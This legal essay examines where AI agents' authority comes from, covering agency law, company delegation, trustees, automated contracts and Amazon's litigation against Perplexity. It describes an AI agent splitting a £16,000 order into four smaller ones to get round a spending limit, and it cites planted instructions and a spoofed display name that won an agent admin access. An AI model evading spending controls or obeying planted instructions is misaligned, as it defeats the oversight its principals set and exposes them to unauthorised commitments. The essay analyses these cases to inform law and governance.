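Some of these cases become easier once it is clear whom the software acts for. In an example from *Agents Aren't Agents*, a customer asks Alaska Airlines' own AI agent to book a flight for under $300. The agent helps the customer but acts for the airline, and the customer is at best a third party. The paper also describes a hypothetical literary agency, LitAI, that uses AI agents to pitch manuscripts to publishers. An author who signs up has an agency relationship with the company, not with its software.

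*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by an overlapping team (Cheong, Hua and colleagues), argues that there is a more basic difficulty. Agency law assumes that one principal controls one agent. Control of an AI agent is "polyadic", meaning that its trainer, host, developer and user all share it. The user usually has no contract with most of these parties and cannot see what they have done. Outsiders can also interfere by planting instructions in documents that the agent reads. In one case the paper cites, a false display name in a new channel was enough to obtain administrator access. The paper concludes that it is indeterminate who the principal is.

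In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) uses the term "shadow principal" for a developer that has persistent and extensive influence, much of it hidden, over an AI agent that supposedly acts for its user. Lee argues that agency law has no adequate tools for dealing with such a company. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, had already used the phrase more widely, to include platforms and advertisers. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a developer that configures its shopping agent to favour shops that share revenue with the developer.

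These arguments show that many parties influence what an AI agent does, but not that all of them could be sources of its authority. When the furniture maker's agent accepts the oak, it uses a power to buy on the furniture maker's account. The model's developer does not have that power, however much its training shaped the reply, so the first three steps of the trace exclude the developer.

Hidden influence matters more at the sixth step. If the managing director told the agent to buy at the best price, but the developer's settings steered it to a more expensive merchant, the purchase may fall outside the authority the director granted. The director may never discover this, so shadow principals are a concern even when the source of authority is clear.

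Scholars also dispute whether agency law can cope with AI agents. Cheong and colleagues think AI agents cannot fulfil the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience that the law expects of an agent. They would spread responsibility across the supply chain by statute, and they point to the US Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which coordinates the responsibilities of advisers, broker-dealers and custodians. Desai and Riedl worry that the more independence the law attributes to software, the more its makers will try to limit their own liability for what "their agents" do.

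Lee would keep agency law and rework its tools, including the duty of loyalty, to take account of developers. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* also favours adaptation, arguing that nobody can foresee enough of the complications to design a new framework from scratch. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that attributing an AI system's acts to people through agency serves the practical purposes of legal personhood without making the system a person.

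Supporters of adaptation can also point out that agency law has always covered more than one principal with one agent. Under the Restatement, two or more principals may appoint the same agent for a transaction, and an agent who acts for both sides must tell each of them so. But these rules apply to principals who have agreed to be represented. A developer who quietly favours certain shops has not appointed the agent to buy anything, so the rules would need real changes to cover the developer.

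Scholars disagree about whether agency law becomes more useful as AI agents become more autonomous. Kolt suggests that agency might be a spectrum, with the case for applying agency law growing stronger as autonomy increases. Kolt also quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who thinks that agency stops being useful just where the speed, autonomy and opacity of AI cause the most trouble. The two views are compatible if they concern different uses of agency law. More autonomous software resembles a human agent more closely, which makes the rules on scope of authority more relevant, but it is also harder to supervise, which makes an agent's duties harder to enforce.

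Courts have begun to use agency reasoning against suppliers. According to the trade outlet PYMNTS, a court allowed discrimination claims against the software company Workday to proceed on the theory that its AI screening tool functioned as an agent of the employers who used it. This theory exposes Workday to direct liability alongside the employers. The ruling did not decide the claims. It concerns responsibility for harm, so it does not suggest that Workday could hire anyone on an employer's behalf.

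Congress could make the user the source of an AI agent's authority in consumer products. The Regulatory Review describes the AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2026, which would require agents to operate under a user's authorisation that is documented, limited in scope and revocable. Agents would also have to keep records of what they did.

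## Authority from an office, a job or a legal instrument

An AI agent acting for a company usually gets its authority from an employee, who gets it from the board of directors, which gets it from the company's constitution, known in Britain as its articles. *The Companies (Model Articles) Regulations 2008* set out standard articles for private companies in the UK. Article 3 lets the directors exercise all the company's powers. Article 5 lets them delegate those powers to any person or committee, on whatever terms they think fit, and authorise further delegation.

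If the furniture maker uses these articles, authority to buy timber might reach an AI agent like this:

1. The articles give the company's powers to the directors.
2. The board passes a resolution adopting a schedule of spending limits, which lists each post and the amount its holder may commit.
3. The schedule lets the purchasing manager commit up to £10,000 per order.
4. The company appoints someone to that post.
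5. The new manager sets up an AI agent to order materials.

Directors ordinarily have to make a board resolution together. Articles 7 and 8 require a majority at a meeting or the agreement of every director entitled to vote, so an email in which one of several directors writes "let the AI do the purchasing" is not a board decision. Article 15 requires the company to keep a written record of directors' decisions for at least ten years, so anyone checking the chain of authority can ask to see it.

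Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has a similar structure. Section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* puts the board in charge of the company's business, and section 142(a) leaves officers' titles and duties to the bylaws or a board resolution. Many small companies have no schedule of limits, so an employee's authority depends on instructions and on whatever the job implies. This makes it harder to say how much an AI agent may spend.

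### The role's limits and the AI agent's limits

An AI agent can exercise no more authority than the role it acts for, so the purchasing manager could give it a limit of £3,000 but not £12,000. The role's other restrictions also apply to the agent. If the manager may buy only timber and fittings, the agent has no authority to buy an £8,000 van. An agent that works for two managers also cannot add their limits together to place a £20,000 order.

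*Agency reimagined* (2026), a note by the Australian law firm Thomson Geer, advises companies to write down which decisions each AI agent may make, which actions it may start and where a person must approve. Because of apparent authority, a merchant who has never seen these written limits may still be able to enforce an order that exceeds them. A company should therefore also build the limits into its purchasing system, so that an excessive order never reaches the merchant.

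### When someone leaves the role

Authority that comes with a post belongs to whoever holds the post. When the purchasing manager resigns, their authority ends, and so does the authority of the AI agent they set up, even though its password still works. The next manager receives the same £10,000 limit from the schedule but has not yet agreed to let this agent use it. The company should therefore suspend the agent on the day the old manager leaves and restart it when the new one agrees.

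The board could avoid the interruption by making the grant itself, for example by resolving that the purchasing department may use the system for orders of up to £10,000. A change of directors would not end that grant, because the board made it as a body, and article 5 lets the current directors alter or revoke it. Somebody still has to supervise the agent while the manager's post is empty, so the resolution should name a deputy.

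The personnel database may not show when an office ends. Under article 18, a person stops being a director as soon as a court makes a bankruptcy order against them, even if nobody at the company knows about it. In Delaware, an officer whose term has expired ordinarily stays in office until a successor takes over. A system that checks an AI agent's authority against a list of current staff would get both cases wrong.

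### Four orders for one purchase

Suppose the furniture maker wins a contract to fit out a hotel and needs £16,000 of oak in a single delivery. The purchasing manager tells the AI agent to buy it. The purchasing system rejects the order because its limit is £10,000 per order, so the agent places four orders of £4,000 with the same merchant.

| Order | Amount | Check on each order | Running total | Check on the running total |
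|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £4,000 | Accepted | £4,000 | Accepted |
| 2 | £4,000 | Accepted | £8,000 | Accepted |
| 3 | £4,000 | Accepted | £12,000 | Rejected |
| 4 | £4,000 | Accepted | £16,000 | Rejected |

The four orders are best treated as one £16,000 purchase, which the manager had no authority to make. The schedule does say "per order", and every order was below the limit, but reading it that literally would let a manager avoid the limit by splitting a purchase, when the limit exists so that someone more senior decides on larger ones. The House of Lords likewise looked beyond the literal wording in Reckitt's case, and US federal purchasing rules expressly forbid officials to break up a purchase merely to stay under a threshold.

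An AI agent can evade the limit without being told to. If its task is to obtain the oak and the system rejects one large order, placing several smaller orders is an obvious way to complete the task. The lack of an instruction does not excuse the manager, because the agent had only the manager's authority to use.

Four similar orders may also be perfectly proper. A company that buys £4,000 of oak each quarter, for whichever customers it then has, makes four purchases. The following facts help to distinguish the two cases:

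- whether the company already knew the full amount it needed when the first order went out;
- whether the orders were for the same job, supplier and delivery;
- whether one part would have been useful without the rest;
- whether the smaller orders followed a refusal.

A log that shows a rejected order for £16,000 and then four orders for £4,000 within a few minutes is strong evidence of splitting.

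It is less clear whether the first two orders, worth £8,000 together, can stand. *Law Of Agency And AI Agent* (Patel, 2026) discusses the Indian rules on agents who exceed their authority, using the example of an AI agent with a ₹50,000 limit that spends ₹200,000. Under sections 227 and 228 of the Indian Contract Act, the result depends on whether the authorised part of the transaction is separable from the rest. If the hotel job needs all the oak, the first two orders are not separable, and probably none of the orders was authorised. If the company could use the boards on other jobs, the case for letting the first two stand is stronger.

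A running total would stop the third order, but the company would by then have bought half the oak it needed. Checking the planned total before the first order is better. The schedule could set a limit of "£10,000 for each purchase, counting together all orders for the same need, whoever places them". The system must also add up orders from different AI agents, since two agents could otherwise place two orders each.

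### What directors can leave to software

Directors hold wider powers than purchasing managers, but the law restricts who can be a director and what a board can delegate. Section 141(b) of Delaware's corporation law requires every director to be a natural person. Section 201B(1) of Australia's Corporations Act requires a director to be an individual aged at least 18.

Some companies have nevertheless announced AI board members. *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell, 2026), a lecture by the Chief Justice of New South Wales, describes several. In 2014, a Hong Kong investment firm, Deep Knowledge Ventures, announced that an algorithm called Vital had joined its board, though only as an observer without a vote. But the firm's managing director said that the board had agreed not to invest without Vital's corroboration. Bell finds this apparent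 veto hard to reconcile with collective decision-making. It probably gave the algorithm more influence than a single vote would have.

Australian directors also cannot delegate their powers to software. Section 198D of the Corporations Act lets them delegate to a committee, a director, an employee or "any other person", and Bell concludes that an AI system is none of these. Directors can delegate purchasing to a manager who uses an AI agent. Under section 190, they are responsible for what the manager does unless they reasonably believed that the manager was reliable and competent and would act in line with directors' duties. Bell asks whether the manager must also be competent in using AI, and whether leaving the whole task to software invalidates the delegation. No court has settled either question. A manager who sets the limits and handles the exceptions is in a much stronger position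 than one who forwards the board's request to a chatbot and returns the answer.

Some decisions cannot be delegated by the full board, even to a committee of directors. Greenwoods' *Can a director delegate their powers and responsibilities* gives the example of authorising a director's conflict of interest under section 175(4)(b) of the UK Companies Act 2006. In Delaware, section 141(c)(2) prevents a committee from changing the bylaws or approving a matter that the statute requires the company to put to its stockholders, apart from the election or removal of directors. An AI agent can draft the papers for such decisions, but it cannot decide on behalf of a committee that lacks the power itself.

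### Directors who rely on AI advice

Directors may use AI to prepare for a decision, but the law may not protect them if its advice turns out to be wrong. Under section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records or on information from its officers, employees and board committees. The section also covers "any other person" whom the company has chosen with reasonable care and whom the director reasonably believes to be an expert on the matter. An AI system is not a person, so its advice does not obviously qualify. A JD Supra article raises the same problem for section 309(b) of the California Corporations Code, which also protects reliance only on listed kinds of people.

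The safer course is for an officer or outside adviser to check the AI system's output and present it as their own advice. That may not be enough if the directors accept the advice without thought, because Delaware law does not protect "blind reliance" on experts (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). Directors who use AI to monitor the company need not understand how machine learning works internally, but they must make a good-faith effort to validate and supervise the system.

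Australian law is more explicit. Section 189 presumes that a director's reliance on an employee, adviser, fellow director or committee is reasonable, provided the director has made "an independent assessment" of the advice. Bell doubts that this gives directors a guaranteed defence for relying on AI output, and asks how they could assess it independently when they cannot see the data or reasoning behind it. The business judgment rule in section 180(2) protects directors who inform themselves and rationally believe that a decision is in the company's best interests. Bell also thinks it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopts an AI recommendation could use this defence.

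*ASIC v Bekier* (2026) was the first Australian case to discuss a board's use of AI. In *The role of AI in corporate governance*, Sharry, Hanson and colleagues (2026) conclude from the case that AI can help directors process and analyse large volumes of board papers but cannot replace their independent judgment. The judge advised boards to adopt formal policies on AI and not to ignore its informal use. Bell suggests that such a policy should require managers to tell the board when they have used AI in a report, how they checked the output and whether they consider it reliable.

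Bell also quotes the legal scholar Patrick O'Malley, who expects courts to ask whether directors used every AI tool that could have improved their information. Bell thinks it is too prescriptive to make boards consult everything available, and would instead ask whether they had enough reliable information to decide. Under either test, a director may use AI to find weaknesses in a proposed takeover, for example, but must still form their own judgment on whether the company should go ahead.

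### Trustees in England and the United States

A trust deed gives named people control of property that they must manage for someone else's benefit. In England, section 11 of the *Trustee Act 2000* lets them authorise "any person" to carry out many of their functions. Unless the trust is a charity, the section excludes four matters:

- whether and how to distribute the trust's assets;
- whether to take fees and other payments from income or capital;
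- the appointment of new trustees;
- any power to delegate that comes from the trust deed or another statute.

Charity trustees have a list of what they may delegate instead, which includes investment and carrying out decisions they have already taken.

Investment is the easiest of these functions to delegate, though the Act sets conditions. Section 15 requires a written agreement and a written policy statement that guides the manager's decisions. Section 22 requires the trustees to keep the arrangement under review and intervene if necessary. Under section 14, they may not accept a term that limits the manager's liability unless this is reasonably necessary. Trustees should check for such a term if the manager is an AI company, since software suppliers commonly include one.

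Trustees who run investment software themselves have not appointed a legal agent. Section 23 protects trustees from liability for a legal agent's mistakes if they took proper care in choosing and reviewing that agent. It probably does not protect them when the mistake comes from their own software, because the investment decision is then theirs.

In *AI and trusteeship*, Brown (2025) says trustees may give AI operational tasks, such as keeping the trust's accounts, recording meetings and analysing investments, but not discretionary decisions. Brown's example of a discretionary decision comes from a 1987 case about a company that owned a hotel in Torquay. One beneficiary was entitled to 46/80 of the trust's shares in the company and asked for the shares themselves. But a majority stake carries control of the company, so those shares were worth more than 46/80 of the total value. The trustees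 had to sell the shares on the open market to be fair to the other beneficiaries.

Brown considers such decisions beyond AI's current capabilities. This is the weaker part of the argument, since a current AI model can work out that a controlling stake is worth more. The legal part does not depend on what AI can do. English law gives the discretion to the trustees and holds them to account for it, so they must still decide whether to follow an AI system's recommendation, however good it is.

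American states rely less on lists and more on what a careful trustee would do. Section 807 of Illinois's trust code, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Delegation by trustee*, begins with a duty not to delegate acts that involve judgment and discretion. It then lets trustees delegate whatever a prudent trustee of comparable skill could properly delegate. Arizona's version, in the Arizona Legislature's *Delegation by trustee*, gives the same permission but omits the opening duty. Both require trustees to take care in choosing the agent, setting the terms of the delegation and reviewing the agent's work.

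Palkowski argues in *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* that the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, which most US states have adopted in some form, may allow trustees to delegate investment to an AI system. The Act does not define "agent", and courts have concentrated on how carefully the trustee delegated. Palkowski would require trustees to investigate the system's record, specify which assets it may buy, keep material decisions for themselves and review the system after each update.

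These are sensible precautions, but the statutes work poorly when the agent is an AI system. Under the Arizona section, the agent owes the trust a duty of reasonable care, and a trustee who has delegated properly is not liable for the agent's actions. If the agent were software, the beneficiaries could lose their claim against the trustee without gaining one against anybody else. A court could avoid this by treating the software as the trustee's tool or the company that runs it as the agent.

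British pension trustees have more specific guidance. The Pensions Regulator's *TPR clarifies expectations for responsible use of AI in workplace pensions* (2026) states that trustees remain accountable for outcomes whether or not AI supported the decision. The regulator expects them to test and monitor their AI systems and to make sure administrators and advisers have similarly robust arrangements.

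### Attorneys and guardians

A power of attorney also names a particular person, usually because the signer trusts them. If that person dies, nobody inherits the power, although the document may name a replacement. An AI agent that the attorney set up therefore has to stop, whereas a new purchasing manager could confirm their predecessor's agent.

In England, an ordinary power of attorney ends if the signer loses mental capacity, while a lasting power of attorney continues. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, the attorney must be an adult, although a trust corporation can also act for property and financial affairs. The attorney must act in the signer's best interests. This means considering the signer's wishes, feelings and beliefs and, where practicable, consulting those who care for them. An attorney can reasonably let an AI agent pay the electricity bill and flag unusual withdrawals.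 The agent could also compare care homes, but the attorney has to decide whether to sell the signer's house to pay for one.

When someone has lost capacity without appointing an attorney, a court can make a guardianship order. In England the court appoints a "deputy", whose powers should be as limited in scope and duration as is reasonably practicable. A deputy has no power over a matter if they know, or have reasonable grounds to believe, that the person can decide it for themselves. Suppose a deputy's AI agent manages the bank account of someone recovering from a brain injury. Once the deputy can see that the person can handle their own spending again, the deputy's authority over that spending ends, and so does the agent's. The bank may not know this, so the deputy has to turn the agent off.

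### Signs of a faulty grant

Some defects are visible before anyone traces a particular act:

- **Shared logins.** Several employees and an AI agent use the same account. The log shows that the account bought the oak but not whose spending limit the order used.
- **The administrator's rights.** A technician installs the AI agent under their own account, which can reach every system in the company. The technician has no authority to buy anything, so the agent has none from that source either.
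- **An empty role.** The records name the purchasing manager as the agent's owner, but the manager left in March and nobody has taken over.
- **No document behind the settings.** The purchasing system shows a £10,000 limit, but nobody can produce the resolution or schedule that set it.

None of these proves that an act was unauthorised. An agent using a shared login may have valid authority from the purchasing manager, but the company will find that authority harder to prove.

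Recent surveys suggest that such defects are common. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation. The Alliance surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026 (*More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent From Human*). Aembit, which sells access management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

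In Baron's survey, 43% of organisations ran AI agents on shared or generic accounts, 31% let them operate under a human user's identity and 36% gave them dedicated identities. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Asked who was mainly responsible for agents' identity and access, 28% named the security team, 21% development or engineering and 19% IT, while 9% reported no clear owner. Most respondents (74%) agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, though only 21% agreed strongly. The headline claim that more than two-thirds cannot clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's is overstated, because it counts everyone who did not answer "very clearly". 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action to its context or to whoever started it.

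The Cloud Security Alliance ran another survey that month, for Token Security, with 418 respondents, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. In addition to that finding, the alliance reported that many agents keep their permissions and credentials long after their intended use has ended. The alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), based on a survey for the security company Zenity, found that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations.

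Bell cites a 2025 survey by the accounting firm PwC in which only 35% of 638 directors in the United States said their boards had incorporated AI into their oversight work. In a survey by Britain's Institute of Directors in March 2025, a quarter of business leaders named the lack of an internal AI policy, strategy or data framework as one of the biggest barriers to adopting AI.

The sponsors of the three security surveys sell remedies for the problems the surveys found, so the figures are better evidence that these problems are widespread than of how widespread they are. The surveys also measure access, not authority. The AI agent that placed four orders of £4,000 stayed within its permissions every time, so a company that checked only permissions would not have counted it as a problem.

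## Authority from contract: users, platforms and counterparties

An AI agent that buys through an online account may need two permissions. Suppose the furniture maker's agent orders screws and varnish from a large online store, using the company's customer account. The company must have allowed the agent to spend its money. The store may also claim a say in whether software can operate the account, usually through its terms of service. Either permission can exist without the other:

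| | The store allows AI agents | The store forbids AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| The company authorised the order | The order binds the company and breaks no terms | If the store fills the order, the company probably has to pay, but the store may close the account |
| The company did not authorise the order | The company may still be bound, through apparent authority or ratification | The company may be bound in the same way, and may also have broken the store's terms |

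### Contracts that no human has read

In the United States, under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the 1999 model law, programs acting for two parties can form a contract even if no human knew what they did or read the terms. A program and a person can also form one, as when a shopper clicks a button knowing that the click will complete the order. A contract requires agreement, and according to the Act's official comments, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. The drafters had preset programs in mind, but they foresaw software that learns from experience and left courts room to interpret the Act accordingly.

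Section 14 explains how a contract can be formed. Whom it binds depends on section 9, which attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. According to the comments, a person's acts include those of a program the person uses as a tool. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract does not lose its effect merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the electronic agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

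None of this makes the software a legal agent. If the furniture maker's agent and a merchant's sales program agree on a price for oak, the contract is between the two companies.

The Act also lets parties undo some mistakes, mainly those made by individuals. Under section 10, an individual who types 100 instead of 10 while dealing with someone else's program can avoid the order if the program gave no chance to correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions about returning the goods and not have benefited from them. A company whose AI agent orders 100 boxes instead of 10 will struggle to use this rule, because no individual made the error.

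Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, regard it as well settled that software can form contracts for its users under the Act. They add that the company operating the software may be a legal agent even though the software is not. If a customer sued the provider of a shopping agent, a court would probably look at how the customer configured the service and what terms the customer accepted. A provider found to be the customer's legal agent would owe the customer a duty of loyalty. Some providers already declare an agency relationship in their terms, perhaps because customers trust a company that accepts such duties. Others may prefer to call themselves independent contractors, but Stern and Greenwood warn that the label has to match how the service works.

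The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. Like section 14, it prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because no human reviewed each step. It also covers attribution in more detail than the American act does. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing the system's actions, that procedure applies between them. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform it.

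The Model Law also bars a party from relying on an automated action that the system's user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. Suppose a fault causes the furniture maker's agent to offer £140,000 for boards worth £14,000. The offer is still the company's act, but a merchant who can see that something has gone wrong cannot hold the company to it.

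The Model Law has the force of law only where a legislature has enacted it, so its effect on a contract depends on the country whose law governs that contract. UNCITRAL publishes a list of the countries that have enacted each of its texts. An older treaty, the UN's 2005 convention on electronic communications in international contracts, already protects automated contracts from the objection that no human reviewed them in the countries that have joined it, including Singapore. Parties can also write the Model Law's rule on surprises into their own contract, even where no legislature has enacted it.

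### Whose knowledge counts

The rule on surprises depends on what a party knew, which is hard to establish when no human was watching. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that set its own prices. One night in April 2017, a fault on Quoine's side cut the exchange off from outside market data. Orders on the exchange became scarce, and its software began to close the positions of two other customers by buying at whatever price was available.

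B2C2's program sold ether, a cryptocurrency, for 10 bitcoin a unit, roughly 250 times the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2's programmer had set that price in advance as a fallback for when the program lacked market data. Quoine, the exchange, reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract because the exchange's terms made completed orders irreversible.

Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake. Under Singapore law, that defence requires, among other things, that the party who gained knew of the other's mistake. The programs had no knowledge in the relevant sense, so the court looked to the programmer. It asked whether, at any time from writing the program until the trades occurred, the programmer had known that only someone acting under a mistake would accept such a price, and had meant to take advantage of it. The programmer had not, so the trades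 stood. The majority also thought the two customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about any term of the contracts.

One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader aware of the circumstances would have thought of the price, and he considered the answer obvious.

The majority's test suits a program that does exactly what its programmer specified, and the court relied on the programs in the case being of that kind. The test suits an agent built on a language model much less well. Suppose a merchant lists oak at £14 instead of £14,000 and a furniture maker's agent accepts at once. Nobody programmed a response to that price. The agent's written reasoning might even include a remark that the listing is probably an error. A court that looked only for a person who knew of the mistake would find none, and the furniture maker would keep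 the oak. Mance's test gives a more sensible result here because it does not depend on finding a programmer who chose the price. No rule yet settles whether the agent's written reasoning would count as the company's knowledge, so a company would do better to make the agent stop and ask when a price is far outside the normal range.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

The leading case on a platform's consent concerns Comet, a web browser that the AI company Perplexity released in 2025. Comet runs on the user's computer and includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which a user can ask to find and buy something on Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next.

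Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the store. According to the complaint, as summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and Perplexity released an update that evaded it within 24 hours. The dispute centred on the user-agent string, a line of text with which a browser identifies itself to a website. Comet's string did not disclose that an AI agent was at work. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and respect Amazon's decisions about agents. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Perplexity publicly called the demand bullying and a threat to user choice.

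Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The federal act allows a civil claim against someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it, if the resulting losses reach $5,000 in a year.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, to last while the two sides argued the case (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots*, 2026). She had called it a close question. She accepted that the Assistant entered accounts with the user's permission, but found strong evidence that it did so without Amazon's. On this view Perplexity needed both permissions, and the user's could not replace Amazon's. The appeals court suspended the injunction while it considered the case.

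### Who "accesses" the store

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit set aside the injunction. Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote for the three-judge panel in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all.

The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and federal law defines that word to include individuals, companies and other associations. The Assistant is none of these. According to the opinion, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", however advanced it may be.

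The remaining question was whose tool the Assistant was. Perplexity compared it to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details without Apple itself accessing the store. Amazon answered that Safari only displays pages and fills in forms, while the Assistant acts autonomously on directions from Perplexity's servers. The panel relied on the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), under which access means entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity's servers exchanged screenshots and instructions with the user's computer but never communicated directly with Amazon's servers; the user's browser did. The panel therefore concluded that the user had accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

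The hacking statute is also a criminal law, and courts read ambiguities in criminal laws in favour of the accused. The panel noted that if Perplexity was violating the statute, as Amazon argued, a customer who asked the Assistant to buy toothpaste might be guilty of aiding the crime. The panel doubted that Congress had intended this.

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the same court had decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a user's contacts from several social networks onto one page. In a promotion, it rewarded users for inviting others and caused messages to go to their friends through Facebook. Facebook told Power Ventures to stop, but it carried on. The court held it liable because it needed authorisation both from the users, who controlled their own pages, and from Facebook, whose servers held the data.

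The panel did not overrule that decision. It noted that the earlier court had assumed, without discussion, that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's computers, and had analysed whether the access was authorised. The claim in Perplexity's case failed on the question of access, so the panel never decided whether a user's permission is enough when the platform objects. *Power Ventures* remains a serious risk for any provider whose own machines log in to a platform with its customers' passwords.

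The opinion applies only to "access" under the hacking statutes and to the facts in the record. The court left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself enters Amazon's servers, and whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. In footnote 5, the court adds that the outcome does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service with users. The furniture maker could therefore lose its account for sending an AI agent to a store that forbids such agents, even if nobody has committed a computer crime.

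McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the decision but thought that Perplexity "might not be out of the woods just yet". In comments on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman compared the decision with a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against a company that supplied ticket-buying software to brokers. To reconcile the two, a court might have to decide at what point a supplier does so much for its customers that the supplier itself is acting, a line Goldman describes as currently invisible. Goldman also worries that users could break a contract without realising it if every website set its own conditions for software.

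### From hacking law to contract

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the case and called Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. In its petition, filed on 18 August, Amazon complained that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for AI agents, as MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026) reported. The court refused on 10 September and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

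*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then changed its approach, taking two steps that rely more on contract law than on hacking law. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and showed Muse's users a notice that unauthorised agents break the conditions they had agreed to. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, which also accuses the company of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. The panel's finding depended on how Comet's parts communicate, so evidence that they communicate differently could reopen the question of who accessed the store.

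A platform may be unable to enforce its terms against an agent's provider, because a contract ordinarily binds only its parties. The user agreed to Amazon's conditions, but the provider may not have. Amazon is in a stronger position against its own customers, but it has little reason to act against them because closing their accounts would reduce its sales. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, notes that Amazon may terminate the accounts of customers who send agents in breach of its terms, but that nothing in the court record suggests it has done so to any user of the Assistant. A technical block is therefore the more likely response.

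### A right to act through an agent

The litigation reflects a dispute over whether the law should let platforms refuse AI agents. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* and *Delegation Rights*, both from July 2026, before the appeal ruling, argue for limiting the platforms' discretion, though for different reasons.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* proposes a strong presumption that users can delegate to an agent whatever access they have. It bases this on the user's autonomy. A surrogate who makes medical decisions for an unconscious patient carries the patient's own authority, so blocking the surrogate blocks the patient. By the same reasoning, a store that shuts out a customer's agent interferes with the customer. The paper also compares an agent to a browser, which a website should not choose for its visitors.

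Platforms can forbid a customer to lend an account to a friend, and it isn't obvious why they shouldn't also be able to forbid the customer to let software use it. The paper argues that the friend might otherwise have paid for an account, while an AI agent would not have. That is true of the agent, but the company that supplies it may gain subscriptions or useful data from each visit. The paper's proposal addresses part of this problem by excluding from protection any agent that collects training data while acting for the customer.

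A customer's right to use an online store comes from the store's terms. If those terms permit only use by hand, the customer cannot authorise an agent to use the store, just as the purchasing manager with a £10,000 limit cannot authorise an agent to spend £12,000. The argument from autonomy is therefore better understood as a reason for legislatures to restrict what the terms can forbid, as they already do with unfair terms in consumer contracts. It doesn't show that users already have a right to send agents.

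*Delegation Rights* makes an economic case for the proposed right and defines it narrowly. The user could revoke it at any time. The agent would act as the user's representative, not as a new account holder, and could do nothing that the user could not. The right would cover only how someone uses an account, so it would not entitle anyone to scrape data, defeat security checks or demand a special interface.

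The paper is mainly concerned with what economists call hold-up. In a simplified example, a developer must spend $6 million to make an agent work reliably on one store, and the agent would then bring the developer and its users $10 million in benefits. Once the developer has spent the money, the store can demand half the benefits by threatening to block the agent. The developer and its users would keep $5 million and end up $1 million worse off. A developer who foresees this never starts, and a project with a net gain of $4 million is lost. In the paper's own model, users, developers and platforms each invest, and the gains are divided by the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over every order in which the parties could have joined. If the platform has a veto, users and developers can gain little without it, so their shares fall and they invest less.

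Giving users an unconditional right removes the threat but leaves the developer too little reason to prevent harm to others. If an agent overloads a site or leaks other people's messages, much of the harm falls on the platform and on strangers. The paper therefore favours "certified delegation", which would set standards for the user's explicit authorisation, revocation, auditing, request rates and limits on data. A platform could exclude any agent that failed these standards, but could not refuse one that met them merely for being automated.

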